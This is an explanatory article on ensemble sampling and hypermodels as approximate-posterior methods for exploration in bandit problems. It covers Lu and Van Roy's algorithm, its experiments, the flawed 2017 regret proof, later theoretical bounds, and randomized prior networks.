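# Ensemble Sampling and Hypermodels: Benjamin Van Roy, Xiuyuan Lu and Colleagues on Approximate Posteriors for Exploration

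## How ensemble sampling approximates Thompson sampling

Ensemble sampling is an algorithm for making a series of choices while learning which ones are good. It keeps a small set of models, each a different plausible account of how rewards depend on actions. In every round, it picks one model at random and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. Xiuyuan Lu and Benjamin Van Roy proposed it in *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) as a tractable approximation to Thompson sampling, a much older method that needs a probability distribution over all possible models. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a neural network of useful size. In 2020, Lu, Van Roy, Vikranth Dwaracherla and others replaced the set of models with a hypermodel, a trained function that turns random numbers into models.

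### Bandit problems and Thompson sampling

In a bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among K actions and sees only the noisy reward of the chosen action. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payout rates has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and the machines that might turn out better. The operators of a website that shows each visitor one of K banner ads face the same problem, since they learn only whether the visitor clicked on the ad shown.

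The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. Write θ for the unknown parameters of the problem, R* for the mean reward of the best action and R_t for the t-th reward received. Over a horizon of T periods,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[R^* - R_t \mid \theta\right].$$

This is frequentist regret, which holds θ fixed. Bayesian regret averages the same quantity over a prior, the probability distribution over θ before any data arrive. An algorithm that settles on the second-best action loses the same amount every period, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

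Thompson sampling chooses actions using the posterior, which is the prior updated on the observed rewards. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions that either succeed or fail. Actions 1 and 2 have each been tried a thousand times, with 600 and 400 successes. Action 3 has been tried five times, with two successes. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, will choose action 1 more or less forever and never learn whether action 3 is better. The common fix is ε-greedy exploration, which chooses an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε. The random choices give action 3 some trials, but they give just as many to action 2, which almost certainly isn't the best.

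Thompson sampling draws one success rate for each action from the posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. In the example, it picks the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. These are also the posterior probabilities that each action is the best, so the method explores only actions that have some chance of being the best.

Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each action, not an outcome. The next outcome of action 1 is very uncertain, since it fails four times in ten, but another thousand trials would barely change the estimate of its rate. A few more trials would quickly reduce the uncertainty about action 3's rate. Only this epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove, is a reason to explore. The noise in outcomes remains however much data one has.

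### Why neural networks put the posterior out of reach

In some problems the posterior is easy to maintain. In a linear bandit, an action's mean reward is the inner product of its known feature vector and an unknown parameter vector θ of dimension d. If the prior and the noise are Gaussian, the posterior is Gaussian too, and updating its mean and d × d covariance matrix after each reward takes little computation.

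A neural network has no such formula, because its weights affect its output through nonlinear functions of each other. One could approximate the posterior by a Gaussian, but Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek point out in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (2018) that this requires computing and inverting a covariance matrix over all the weights. Even the tiny two-layer network in Lu and Van Roy's experiments has 5,050 weights, so its matrix would have about 25 million entries. With a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion. The Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the best-fitting model, also needs this matrix and assumes that the posterior has a single peak. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which move randomly from model to model until the models they reach resemble posterior draws, avoid that assumption but are slow, and Thompson sampling needs a new draw every period.

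A poor approximation can also do more damage in a bandit problem than in ordinary prediction. If the approximate posterior wrongly rules out an action, the algorithm stops trying it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Riquelme and colleagues found that many approximations that had worked well in supervised learning, where the data are given in advance, did worse when used to choose which data to collect.

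### From the bootstrap to ensembles

Van Roy had been working for some years on ways to avoid computing the posterior. In *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, Osband and Van Roy (2015) started from the bootstrap, which refits a model to randomly resampled versions of the data and treats the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. They also showed why this isn't enough on its own. Suppose action 1 always yields a reward of 0.01, while action 2 yields 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing. Action 2 is twice as good on average. But an algorithm that tries each action once will, 98 times in 100, get rewards of 0.01 and 0. No resampling of those two numbers can make action 2 look better, so the algorithm never tries it again. Osband and Van Roy fixed this in their simulations by mixing in artificial observations, one random reward per action, which served as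 a prior.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016), which Lu and Van Roy acknowledge as their inspiration, came a year later. It modified the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run score each action in a video game will lead to, by adding ten output "heads" on top of shared lower layers. At the start of each episode, the program drew one head at random and used it to choose actions until the episode ended. Across 49 Atari games, it reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than the ordinary network with ε-greedy exploration, with less than 20% more running time.

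Bootstrapped DQN had no theory of how closely its heads approximate a posterior. Lu and Van Roy studied bandit problems, a simpler setting where they could choose the randomness so that the ensemble matches the posterior in a case where it is known.

### The algorithm

Ensemble sampling has one setting of its own, the number of models M. It runs as follows.

1. Draw M models independently from the prior.
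2. In each period, draw an index z uniformly from {1, …, M}.
3. Take the action with the highest mean reward under model z.
4. Observe the reward.
5. Update all M models. Each one trains on the observed reward plus a fresh draw of artificial noise of its own.

Every model learns from every reward, including the models that weren't used to choose the action. Without artificial noise, or perturbation, their estimates would soon converge. Ensemble sampling therefore randomizes each model's starting point and adds noise to each reward it learns from.

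Each model in the ensemble keeps its noise draws permanently. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, compare this with perturbed-history exploration, which maintains a single model and redraws the noise on the entire history every period. Over T periods, the redrawing takes work proportional to T². Ensemble sampling draws M new numbers per period, one for each model, regardless of how long the history is.

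For the linear bandit, Lu and Van Roy give an explicit update. Let the prior be N(μ₀, Σ₀) and the reward noise have variance σ². After the algorithm takes the action with feature vector $A_t$ and observes $R_{t+1}$, it computes

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \left(\Sigma_t^{-1} + \frac{A_t A_t^\top}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1},$$

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1,m} = \tilde\theta_{t,m} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma_{t+1} A_t \left(R_{t+1} + \tilde W_{t+1,m} - A_t^\top \tilde\theta_{t,m}\right), \qquad m = 1, \dots, M.$$

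Here $\tilde\theta_{t,m}$ is the parameter vector of model m, and $\tilde W_{t+1,m}$ is its perturbation, drawn from N(0, σ²), the same distribution as the real noise. The first line is the standard covariance update for a Gaussian posterior, which depends on the actions but not the rewards, so all M models share one covariance matrix. The second line shifts each model's parameters in proportion to its error, the difference between its noisy copy of the reward and the reward it predicted.

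The same models solve a least-squares problem:

$$\tilde\theta_{t,m} = \arg\min_{\nu}\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\left(R_{\tau+1} + \tilde W_{\tau+1,m} - A_\tau^\top \nu\right)^2 + (\nu - \tilde\theta_{0,m})^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (\nu - \tilde\theta_{0,m}).$$

The sum rewards a good fit to the model's own perturbed data, and the last term penalises distance from its random starting point. Setting all the perturbations to zero and starting at μ₀ would give the posterior mean, the single model a greedy algorithm would act on.

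### A worked example

Suppose an unknown number θ has prior N(0, 1), and the only action gives a reward of θ plus noise of variance 1. The observed reward is 2. The prior and the observation are equally reliable, so the exact posterior is N(1, 1/2), with its mean halfway between 0 and 2.

In an ensemble, a model that starts at $\tilde\theta_0$ and draws perturbation $\tilde W$ moves to

$$\tilde\theta_1 = \frac{\tilde\theta_0 + (2 + \tilde W)}{2}.$$

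A model that starts at 0.6 and draws a perturbation of −0.4 trains on a reward of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and moves to 1.1. Another starts at −1.0, draws 0.8, trains on 2.8 and moves to 0.9. Across all possible draws, the starting point and the perturbation are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the updated models have mean (0 + 2 + 0)/2 = 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Since a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, each updated model is an exact draw from N(1, 1/2).

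The example also shows why both kinds of perturbation are necessary. With random starting points but no noise on the rewards, the variance after one observation would be 1/4, half what it should be, and that fraction shrinks as data come in. After nine observations, the variance would be 1/100 instead of 1/10. An agent using such an ensemble would become confident too soon and stop exploring. The two models above also happened to land close together, at 1.1 and 0.9, although the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.7. Chance results like this are common when M is small, and they are the main drawback of using a finite set.

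The match with the posterior is exact only when the actions are fixed in advance. Lu and Van Roy prove that for any fixed sequence of actions, the M models are independent draws from the posterior given the rewards, a result they note was already known. When the ensemble chooses its own actions, the perturbations influence which data it collects, and the proof no longer applies. Lu and Van Roy offered a regret theorem to cover this case, but in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022), Wen, Lu and Van Roy acknowledged a flaw in it.

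### Neural networks

For a neural network $g_\theta$ that predicts an action's reward, Lu and Van Roy keep the least-squares problem and put the network in place of the inner product. If each weight has prior variance λ, model m tries to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\left(R_{\tau+1} + \tilde W_{\tau+1,m} - g_\theta(A_\tau)\right)^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left\lVert \theta - \tilde\theta_{0,m}\right\rVert^2.$$

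Each model in the ensemble takes a few steps of stochastic gradient descent per period, starting from its current weights. The compute per period therefore stays constant, and the method doesn't use a covariance matrix.

The match is no longer exact, though, even for fixed actions. The loss can have many local minima, and a few gradient steps may not reach any of them. In the reviews of *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) for NIPS, a machine-learning conference, one referee asked how many steps are necessary and whether the analysis accounts for stopping short of the minimum. The analysis does not account for this. The referee also pointed out that the updates require storing the entire history of observations.

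Ensemble sampling acts on one model at a time, whereas ordinary ensemble learning averages the models' predictions or takes a vote, because the combination is more accurate than any one member. Averaging the models at 1.1 and 0.9 gives 1.0, the posterior mean, and an algorithm that acts on the posterior mean is greedy. Averaging removes the disagreement that drives exploration. Osband and colleagues tested both uses with their ten-headed network. After training, a vote of the heads often scored higher than any single head. But on a chain of states with the large reward at the far end, an agent that followed the majority vote during training failed to explore, while one that followed a single random head per episode succeeded.

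### The 2017 experiments

Lu and Van Roy began with a problem where exact Thompson sampling is possible. It has 50 independent actions, each with a mean reward drawn from N(0, 1), and noise of variance 1. Averaged over 2,000 simulated problems, the regret per period came closer to that of Thompson sampling as the ensemble size M increased. One referee noticed that the ensembles did better than Thompson sampling for roughly the first hundred periods and worse afterward. Russo and colleagues offer what seems to be the explanation. A small ensemble contains fewer candidate models and so behaves more greedily, which helps over a short horizon but risks settling on the wrong action over a long one.

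For problems of the same type, Lu and Van Roy looked for the smallest number of models, M, that kept expected regret per period at T = 2000 within 0.03 of Thompson sampling's, averaging over 10,000 simulations. The required number grew more slowly than the number of actions, which is better than their theorem would suggest. Slower growth saves computation because every added model has to be trained.

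The next two experiments used neural networks, for which there was no exact method to compare against. In the first, a single neuron determined the rewards. Each of the 100 actions a was a vector of 100 inputs with mean reward max(0, θᵀa), where the weights θ were drawn from a Gaussian prior. Ten models were enough to beat ε-greedy with its best-tuned settings, and 50 models had regret orders of magnitude lower.

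The second test used a two-layer network with 50 hidden units, again with 100 inputs and 100 actions. It compared ensemble sampling with dropout and two versions of ε-greedy, one with a fixed ε and one with an ε that shrinks over time. Dropout switches off random units, so repeated predictions for the same action differ, and some researchers had proposed treating that variation as a rough posterior. Lu and Van Roy tried dropping probabilities from 0.25 to 0.9. Dropout seemed to do worse than ε-greedy, the shrinking ε tended to beat the fixed one, and ensemble sampling with a moderate number of models beat them all by a wide margin. In the tutorial's version of this test, which used different training settings, 30 models were enough to do very well.

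These results are good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, as the tasks were designed to ensure. The true network was drawn from the same prior as the ensemble's starting points and had almost the same architecture, and the algorithm was given the noise variance. People choosing ads or treatments don't have a prior this good. The noise was also fairly mild. By a rough calculation, θᵀa in the single-neuron task has a standard deviation of about 18 across actions, compared with 10 for the noise. One referee asked for more convincing experiments, and another wanted a comparison with a sampling-based method and an explanation of how the authors had tuned the learning rates.

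Later work fills in some of this, mostly by testing variants of the 2017 algorithm. Riquelme and colleagues ran bootstrapped ensembles of five and ten networks on real and synthetic problems. The ensembles helped a good deal on some tasks but could not solve the synthetic problems that were hardest to explore. They had no penalty tying each network to its own random start, so the results bear more on the general idea than on Lu and Van Roy's specific algorithm. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), from a DeepMind team, reports experiments with up to 1,000 actions and 50,000 periods, but random networks still generated the rewards. On a separate suite of small reinforcement-learning tasks, the team found that an ensemble whose members differ only in their initial weights behaves much like a single network. Adding a fixed random network to each member greatly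 improved exploration.

Beating ε-greedy on synthetic tasks may also be weak evidence of how a method will perform on real data, where ε-greedy can be hard to beat. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) compared a neural ε-greedy algorithm with an approximate Thompson sampling method based on Langevin dynamics, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, though it did not test ensemble sampling. On a dataset of forest cover types, ε-greedy had a cumulative regret of about 4,600, against 7,600 for the Thompson method, and on a dataset of mushrooms about 150 against 350. On census data, the Thompson method had slightly lower regret.

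The closest work to a direct follow-up is by Sun and colleagues, who ran ensembles of ten networks for 10,000 periods on reward functions that did not come from a neural network, such as the negative distance to a hidden point. The ensembles' regret was competitive with that of three other neural bandit algorithms. They needed much less computation to choose an action than the two algorithms that compute an explicit measure of uncertainty for each action, and they updated faster than the third, which redraws its noise. But all ten networks started from the same weights, and the perturbations had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the real noise. By the logic of the worked example, that ensemble is much too narrow to be a set of posterior samples, yet it still explored well enough.

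## What has been proved about ensemble sampling

Experiments like these show how many models were enough on particular tasks, but not how that number must grow with the number of actions or the length of the run. Lu and Van Roy tried to answer that in 2017 with a theorem about linear bandits, but their proof was wrong. The first rigorous regret bound for ensemble sampling came in 2022. Other researchers have since cut the number of models a proof requires from about one per period to a few per dimension, ignoring large constants.

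Nearly all of this work concerns linear bandits, where exact Thompson sampling is easy. A NeurIPS referee objected to this focus in 2017 because ensemble sampling is useful in practice for neural networks, which the paper did not analyze. Wen and colleagues treat the linear case as a sanity check.

### The 2017 theorem

Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest mean rewards. The theorem states that if

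$$M \ge \frac{4K}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4KT}{\epsilon^3},$$

then for every fixed θ, the regret of ensemble sampling exceeds that of Thompson sampling by at most εΔT. For a fixed ε, the required M grows only logarithmically with the horizon. But the permitted excess is a constant amount per period. To make it grow like √T, ε has to shrink like 1/√T, and M then grows roughly like KT.

The proof compares the distributions from which Thompson sampling and ensemble sampling draw their actions. Thompson sampling chooses action $a$ with probability $p_t(a)$, the posterior probability that $a$ is the best action. Ensemble sampling chooses it with probability $\hat p_t(a)$, the fraction of the $M$ models under which $a$ is the best.

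For a fixed sequence of actions, the M models are independent draws from the posterior, so $\hat p_t$ is simply the tally of M draws from $p_t$. Sanov's theorem, a standard result on how far such a tally can stray from its source, gives

$$\mathbb{P}\left(d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p_t \,\|\, p_t) \ge x\right) \le (M+1)^K e^{-Mx}.$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. When M is large, the exponential dominates, so a poor match is very unlikely.

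Ensemble sampling chooses its own actions, so Lu and Van Roy required a good match for every possible sequence of past actions, which covers whichever one the algorithm chooses. The chance that at least one sequence gives a poor match is at most the sum of the chances for each sequence. With K actions there are $K^t$ sequences after t periods, too many for this sum to give a useful bound. But if one assigns the noise in advance to the first use of each action, the second use and so on, the posterior and the models depend only on how often the algorithm has taken each action, not on the order. With three actions and ten periods, there are 59,049 sequences but only 66 sets of counts. In general there are at most $(t+1)^K$ sets, and a modest increase in the number of models, M, offsets a factor of that size.

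The last step uses the match between the distributions to bound regret. When $\hat p_t$ and $p_t$ are close, one can draw an action from each so that the two draws nearly always agree, a technique called coupling. With M as large as the theorem requires, the draws disagree with probability at most ε/2, and the chance of a poor match between the distributions adds at most another ε/2. Each failure adds at most Δ to the regret, which gives the total of εΔT over T periods.

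### Where the proof fails

The proof draws its comparison action from $p_t$, the posterior given the data that ensemble sampling has collected. Lu and Van Roy treated the total regret of these comparison actions as the regret of Thompson sampling. Wen and colleagues point out that the two are not equal. Thompson sampling run from the start would have taken its own actions, observed its own rewards and arrived at different posteriors.

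In the earlier example with three actions, suppose that no model in a small ensemble favours action 3, which has an 18% chance of being the best. Ensemble sampling then never takes action 3, so no data arrive about that action and the posterior stays vague about it. The comparison action, which is never carried out, is still action 3 in nearly a fifth of all later periods. A real Thompson sampler would try action 3 a few times and soon learn whether it was good. A large ensemble would rarely neglect such an action, but the equality in the proof can fail whenever the two histories differ.

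Wen and colleagues place the error in Lemma 8, but in the preprint with the full appendix, the faulty step is Lemma 11, and Lemma 8 is a harmless bound on the other part of the sum. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) reports that Lu and Van Roy confirmed the flaw in an updated manuscript.

The same error appears in an analysis of approximate Thompson sampling by Phan and colleagues (2019), who used ensemble sampling as an example. They also proved sublinear regret for a version that mixes in uniformly random actions, but Wen and colleagues attribute that result mainly to the forced exploration.

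### The Bayesian repair

For the 2022 paper, Chao Qin of Columbia University joined Wen, Lu and Van Roy. They proved a bound on Bayesian regret for linear bandits with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise:

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \iota\sqrt{dT\,\mathbb{H}(A_*)} + \eta\, T\sqrt{\frac{K\log(6TM)}{M}}.$$

The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling. $\mathbb{H}(A_*)$ is the entropy of the best action under the prior, which measures the initial uncertainty about which action is best. It is at most log K, and much smaller if the prior is informative. The second term accounts for the extra regret from using M models instead of the posterior, and it goes to zero as M goes to infinity. The factors ι and η depend on the scale of the rewards and the noise, and η may also grow with the number of actions, at most like √(log K).

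This argument avoids the 2017 error because it doesn't involve a separate run of Thompson sampling. Wen and colleagues show that any algorithm's Bayesian regret is at most the first term plus a penalty for each period. The penalty depends on the distance between the algorithm's distribution over actions and the posterior distribution of the best action, both given the algorithm's own history. This distance is zero for exact Thompson sampling. For ensemble sampling, they bound it by counting, much as in 2017, which is why K appears in the second term. They conjecture that a better argument would replace K with d.

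M has to be about KT/d for the second term to be no larger than the first, ignoring logarithms. (Two later comparison tables list dT, but the paper gives KT/d, which follows from the formula.) When K = d, this is one model per period. An ensemble of that size could use a new model in every period, so maintaining all of them saves nothing. Janz and colleagues conclude that needing an ensemble that grows linearly with T largely defeats the purpose of the method. The bound also doesn't apply directly to infinite action sets. Approximating the unit ball with a finite set requires a number of actions exponential in d, and M would have to grow with that number.

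### Frequentist bounds with small ensembles

Frequentist proofs have to cover every θ, including values that a prior would make unlikely, and they usually rely on optimism. A model is optimistic if the highest reward it predicts for any action is at least the true mean reward of the best action. When an algorithm acts on an optimistic model, it loses at most the amount by which the model overestimates the chosen action's reward, and taking that action generates data that reduce such errors. So it is enough to show that the algorithm draws an optimistic model with at least some constant probability in every period.

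That is fairly easy for Thompson sampling, which uses fresh randomness each time. But the models in an ensemble keep their old noise, and the shared data has made them depend on one another by the time the algorithm draws one.

Janz and colleagues avoided this in a 2023 preprint. With an ensemble of order d log T, they proved the first regret bound of order √T in a linear bandit that didn't need M to grow linearly with T. The result also covers infinite action sets. Ignoring logarithms, their bound is of order d^(5/2)√T, which is worse than Thompson sampling's d^(3/2)√T by a factor of d. They also had to change the algorithm slightly, so that in each period it flips a coin to decide whether to add the chosen model's perturbation to the best estimate or subtract it. Their regret bound gets worse as M increases, which they regard as a possible weakness of the analysis.

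In *Improved Regret of Linear Ensemble Sampling*, Lee and Oh (2024) built on this and proved a regret bound of d^(3/2)√T, but with an ensemble of order K log T models, where K is the number of actions. The better bound isn't worth the larger ensemble when there are many more actions than dimensions.

Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, obtained both the better rate and the smaller ensemble without the coin flip. They track each model's accumulated noise in one direction of parameter space. Each action adds Gaussian noise whose variance depends on how closely the action points in that direction. This is like running a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, for a time equal to that variance, so the algorithm's choices affect only how fast time passes. All M models see the same actions, so time passes at the same rate for each, which leaves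 M independent Brownian motions to study. The researchers show that with high probability, at least a tenth of these are above the necessary level at every moment, and then extend the result to all directions.

Most of the d log T comes from the extension to all directions. As data accumulate, the geometry of the problem can change by a factor that grows with T, so the proof needs an ever finer grid of directions. In *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, Hwang and Oh (2026) avoid this by changing the algorithm to discard all the perturbations and draw new ones that match the current data whenever the data about some direction have roughly doubled. The geometry barely changes between redraws, so order d log d + d log log T models are enough. They also prove a regret of order d√(T log K) when there is a finite set of K actions at each step, which is lower when K is much smaller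 than eᵈ.

In a simulation with d = 30 and T = 10,000, Hwang and Oh's algorithm had about the same regret with 178 models as ordinary ensemble sampling with 553, and ran about 30% faster. They chose both sizes from the growth rates with the constants set to 1, so both ensembles were smaller than the theorems require. The refresh also works against the wider purpose of the method, because drawing perturbations that match the current data requires the kind of matrix that ensembles of neural networks are meant to avoid.

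| Result | Year | Regret | Ensemble size | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Van Roy | 2017 | Thompson sampling's + εΔT (proof flawed) | (K/ε²) log(KT/ε³) | finite |
| Wen and colleagues | 2022 | √(dT log K), Bayesian | KT/d | finite |
| Janz and colleagues | 2023 | d^(5/2)√T | d log T | any bounded set |
| Lee and Oh | 2024 | d^(3/2)√T | K log T | finite |
| Janz and colleagues | 2026 | d^(3/2)√T | d log T | any bounded set |
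| Hwang and Oh | 2026 | d^(3/2)√T | d log d + d log log T | any bounded set |

The table omits constants, and its regret bounds from 2022 onward omit logarithms of T.

### Why very small ensembles can fail

Janz and colleagues also proved in 2026 that M can't be much smaller than d in general. If the action set is the unit ball and M is at most d/2, then for some θ, regret is at least T/4 at every horizon T, with probability at least one half.

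To see why, suppose there are two dimensions and one model, which starts at (1, 0). On the unit ball, the best action under a model points in the model's direction, so the first action is (1, 0). Its reward depends only on the first coordinate of θ, so the update moves the model along the first axis. The next action then lies on that axis too, and the algorithm never learns anything about the second coordinate.

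With more models, the same thing happens in the span of their starting points, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. Every action the algorithm takes lies in the span, and every update keeps the models there. If M is at most d/2, the span has at most half the dimensions of the space. Then, for some θ of length 1, the chance is at least 1/2 that no action in the span has a mean reward above about 0.71, while the best action in the ball has a mean reward of 1. More perturbation doesn't help, because it also moves the models only along actions already taken.

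This argument depends on the shape of the action set. If the algorithm chooses from a finite list, the best action under a model can lie outside the span, and taking it adds a new direction. The result doesn't conflict with the 2017 experiment in which ten models did well with 100 inputs, because that task had a list of 100 actions. But it shows that in the worst case, ensemble sampling needs more computation per period than Thompson sampling in a linear bandit, because it has to update at least d/2 models.

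### How large the constants are

For K = d = 50 and T = 2000, about the scale of the 2017 experiment with independent actions, the 2017 formula gives about 396,000 models when ε = 0.1. That would still allow extra regret of εΔ, or about 0.45 per period, since the best and worst of 50 standard Gaussian means typically differ by about 4.5. This is fifteen times the tolerance of 0.03 that Lu and Van Roy used in their simulations. Matching that tolerance would take more than 100 million models.

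The 2022 bound isn't informative for small ensembles either. With 50 models, its second term is about 20 per period by a rough calculation, but no algorithm could typically lose more than about 4.5 per period.

The February 2026 theorem of Janz and colleagues requires M to be at least 2000 d log(T/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. At δ = 0.01, that is about 1.2 million models. Much of this comes from rounding up to get a simple formula, and the condition they start from requires only about 21,000. The regret bound is also loose. With the same values, the explicit version in their proof exceeds 100 million, although regret over 2,000 periods on the unit ball can't exceed 4,000.

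They also analyse a version of the algorithm with far more noise. It multiplies each model's deviation from the best estimate by a factor of roughly 500 here, so the models don't resemble posterior samples. Frequentist proofs for Thompson sampling also inflate the posterior, though the factor originally proposed was of order √(d log T). These theorems establish how the required ensemble size grows with d, K and T, but they don't explain why tens of models worked in the experiments.

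### Beyond linear rewards

In 2022, Wen and colleagues suggested a way to extend their bound to neural networks. Under suitable conditions, training a very wide network approximates inference with a Gaussian process, whose posterior is known, and their bound extends to Gaussian processes when the number of actions is finite. They left the details to future work.

Sun and colleagues proved frequentist bounds for two nonlinear settings in October 2025. One is the generalised linear bandit, where the mean reward, such as the probability of a click, is a known nonlinear function of the inner product. Hwang and Oh list the result as a regret of order d^(3/2)√T + d^(9/2), with order K log T models and a finite, fixed set of actions. The d^(9/2) term doesn't grow with T, but ignoring constants, it is the larger term until T reaches d⁶, which is about 16 billion periods for d = 50.

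Their bound for neural networks has the form d̃^(3/2)√T, where d̃ is an effective dimension that comes from the neural tangent kernel. This kernel describes networks so wide that training barely changes their weights. Such networks behave almost like linear models with fixed features, so the argument for linear models also applies to them. The two-layer network in the 2017 experiments had 50 hidden units, far too few for this approximation to hold.

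## Hypermodels: generating models from a random index

Training an ensemble of M models takes about M times as much computation as training one, so people who use large neural networks have mostly kept to tens of models. In *Hypermodels for Exploration* (2020), Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues argued that ensembles this small can approximate the posterior poorly. They proposed training a single function that turns random numbers into models. The models it produces share its parameters, so one training step can improve all of them, whereas a step on one ensemble member doesn't improve the others.

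### Definition and parameter count

The base model $g_\theta$ predicts rewards from actions, as before. A hypermodel is a function $h_\nu$, with trainable parameters ν, that takes an index z and returns parameters for the base model. The index is a random vector from a fixed reference distribution $p_z$. Together, the hypermodel and the reference distribution define a distribution over base models:

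$$\theta = h_\nu(z), \qquad z \sim p_z.$$

For Thompson sampling, the agent draws a new index each period, computes θ and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under $g_\theta$.

An ensemble is the special case in which z is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in one of M equally likely positions and 0 everywhere else. The parameters ν then form a matrix whose M columns are the parameter vectors of the M models, and the product νz equals one of those columns.

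A linear hypermodel draws z from N(0, I) and computes

$$h_\nu(z) = a + Bz.$$

The vector a is the average model, and each column of B is a direction in which the models differ. The resulting θ is Gaussian with mean a and covariance BBᵀ. A hypernetwork replaces a + Bz with a neural network with weights ν, so the parameters it produces need not be Gaussian.

For a base network with a million weights, the sizes compare as follows.

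| Hypermodel | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 30 models | 30 million |
| Linear, index of dimension 30 | 31 million |
| Hypernetwork with 100 units in its last hidden layer | at least 101 million |
| Linear, index of dimension one million | about a trillion |

The linear hypermodel with an index of dimension 30 is slightly larger than the ensemble of 30, so it saves no memory. It can generate an unlimited number of distinct models, although they differ in only 30 directions. Covering every possible Gaussian over the weights would take a trillion parameters, as many as the covariance matrix that made the exact approach impractical. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest restricting B to reduce the number of parameters. For instance, if each weight depended on only 10 of the 30 index components, the hypermodel would need 11 million parameters.

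### The training loss

The loss extends the one for ensembles. In the notation used there, with noise variance σ² and prior variance λ, and leaving out a constant factor, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\left(R_{\tau+1} + \sigma u_\tau^\top z - g_{h_\nu(z)}(A_\tau)\right)^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left\lVert h_\nu(z) - h_{\nu_0}(z)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

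The expectation averages over indices, and each gradient step estimates it from small batches of indices and past observations. As before, the sum rewards a good fit to the perturbed data and the last term penalises distance from a starting point. That starting point is now the model that index z gave under the initial parameters ν₀.

The noise comes from $u_\tau$, a random vector of the same length as the index z. (The 2020 paper calls this vector a, the same letter it uses for the average model.) The agent draws $u_\tau$ once, when it observes the reward, and stores it with the observation. Suppose the index has two components, σ is 1 and the stored vector is (0.6, 0.8). The agent always trains the model for index (1, 0) on the observed reward plus 0.6, and the model for index (−1, 0.5) on the observed reward minus 0.2. If the agent drew new noise at every gradient step instead, the noise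 would average out and the models for all indices would end up fitting the same data.

An ensemble can store a separate noise value for each model, but a Gaussian index has infinitely many values. The product $u_\tau^\top z$ gives each index value consistent noise from a single low-dimensional vector, $u_\tau$. When z is Gaussian, $u_\tau$ has length 1, so the noise on each observation has the required variance σ² across indices. With a one-hot index and a Gaussian $u_\tau$, the product selects one entry of $u_\tau$, which recovers the perturbed update for ensembles.

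The noise on different observations should also be independent, but here it is only approximately so. The correlation between the noise on two observations is the inner product of their stored vectors. Its magnitude is typically about 0.18 for an index of dimension 30 and shrinks as the dimension grows.

In a linear bandit, the best hypermodel under the loss is itself linear, with a equal to the posterior mean and BBᵀ close to the posterior covariance. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed an algorithm of this form in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*. They proved that with an index dimension of order d log T, BBᵀ stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true covariance throughout the run with high probability, even though the algorithm chooses its own actions. The regret is of order d^(3/2)√T, ignoring logarithms, which matches the frequentist bound for Thompson sampling. The constants are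 again large. For d = 50, T = 2000, a standard Gaussian prior and a 1% chance of failure, their formula gives an index dimension of about 210,000, although 50 is enough to represent any Gaussian over 50 parameters.

### Prior networks

Gradient descent works best from small initial weights, but a neural network with small weights predicts values near zero for every action, whatever the index. The untrained models therefore make nearly the same predictions, and the agent has no reason to explore. Large initial weights would give varied predictions, but Dwaracherla and colleagues note that training from them tends to be too slow to be practical.

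Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already solved this problem for ensembles. Each of their models adds the output of a trainable network to that of a prior network, whose random weights stay fixed during training. The trainable network's output starts near zero, so the prior network determines the initial predictions. Training fits the sum to the data, and the trainable network learns the difference between the prior and the posterior. Where there are no data, the models' predictions still differ because their prior networks differ.

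For linear models with Gaussian noise, adding a prior network is equivalent to penalising distance from a random starting point. In the earlier worked example, where a model moved from 0.6 to 1.1, the prior network's output would stay fixed at 0.6 and a trainable correction would go from 0 to 0.5. But in deep reinforcement learning, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer found that adding a prior network worked significantly better than the penalty. They suggest that prior beliefs are easier to impose on a network's few outputs than on its many weights, and that the initial weights no longer have to serve as both a prior and a good place to start training.

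A hypermodel needs a different prior network for each index, so it generates the prior network's weights from the index z through a fixed random matrix. In the 2020 experiments with neural networks, ensembles with prior networks had much lower regret than ensembles without them at every size tested. When the prior weights varied far too little, the linear hypermodel explored too little and its regret was very high. Too much variation raised its regret less.

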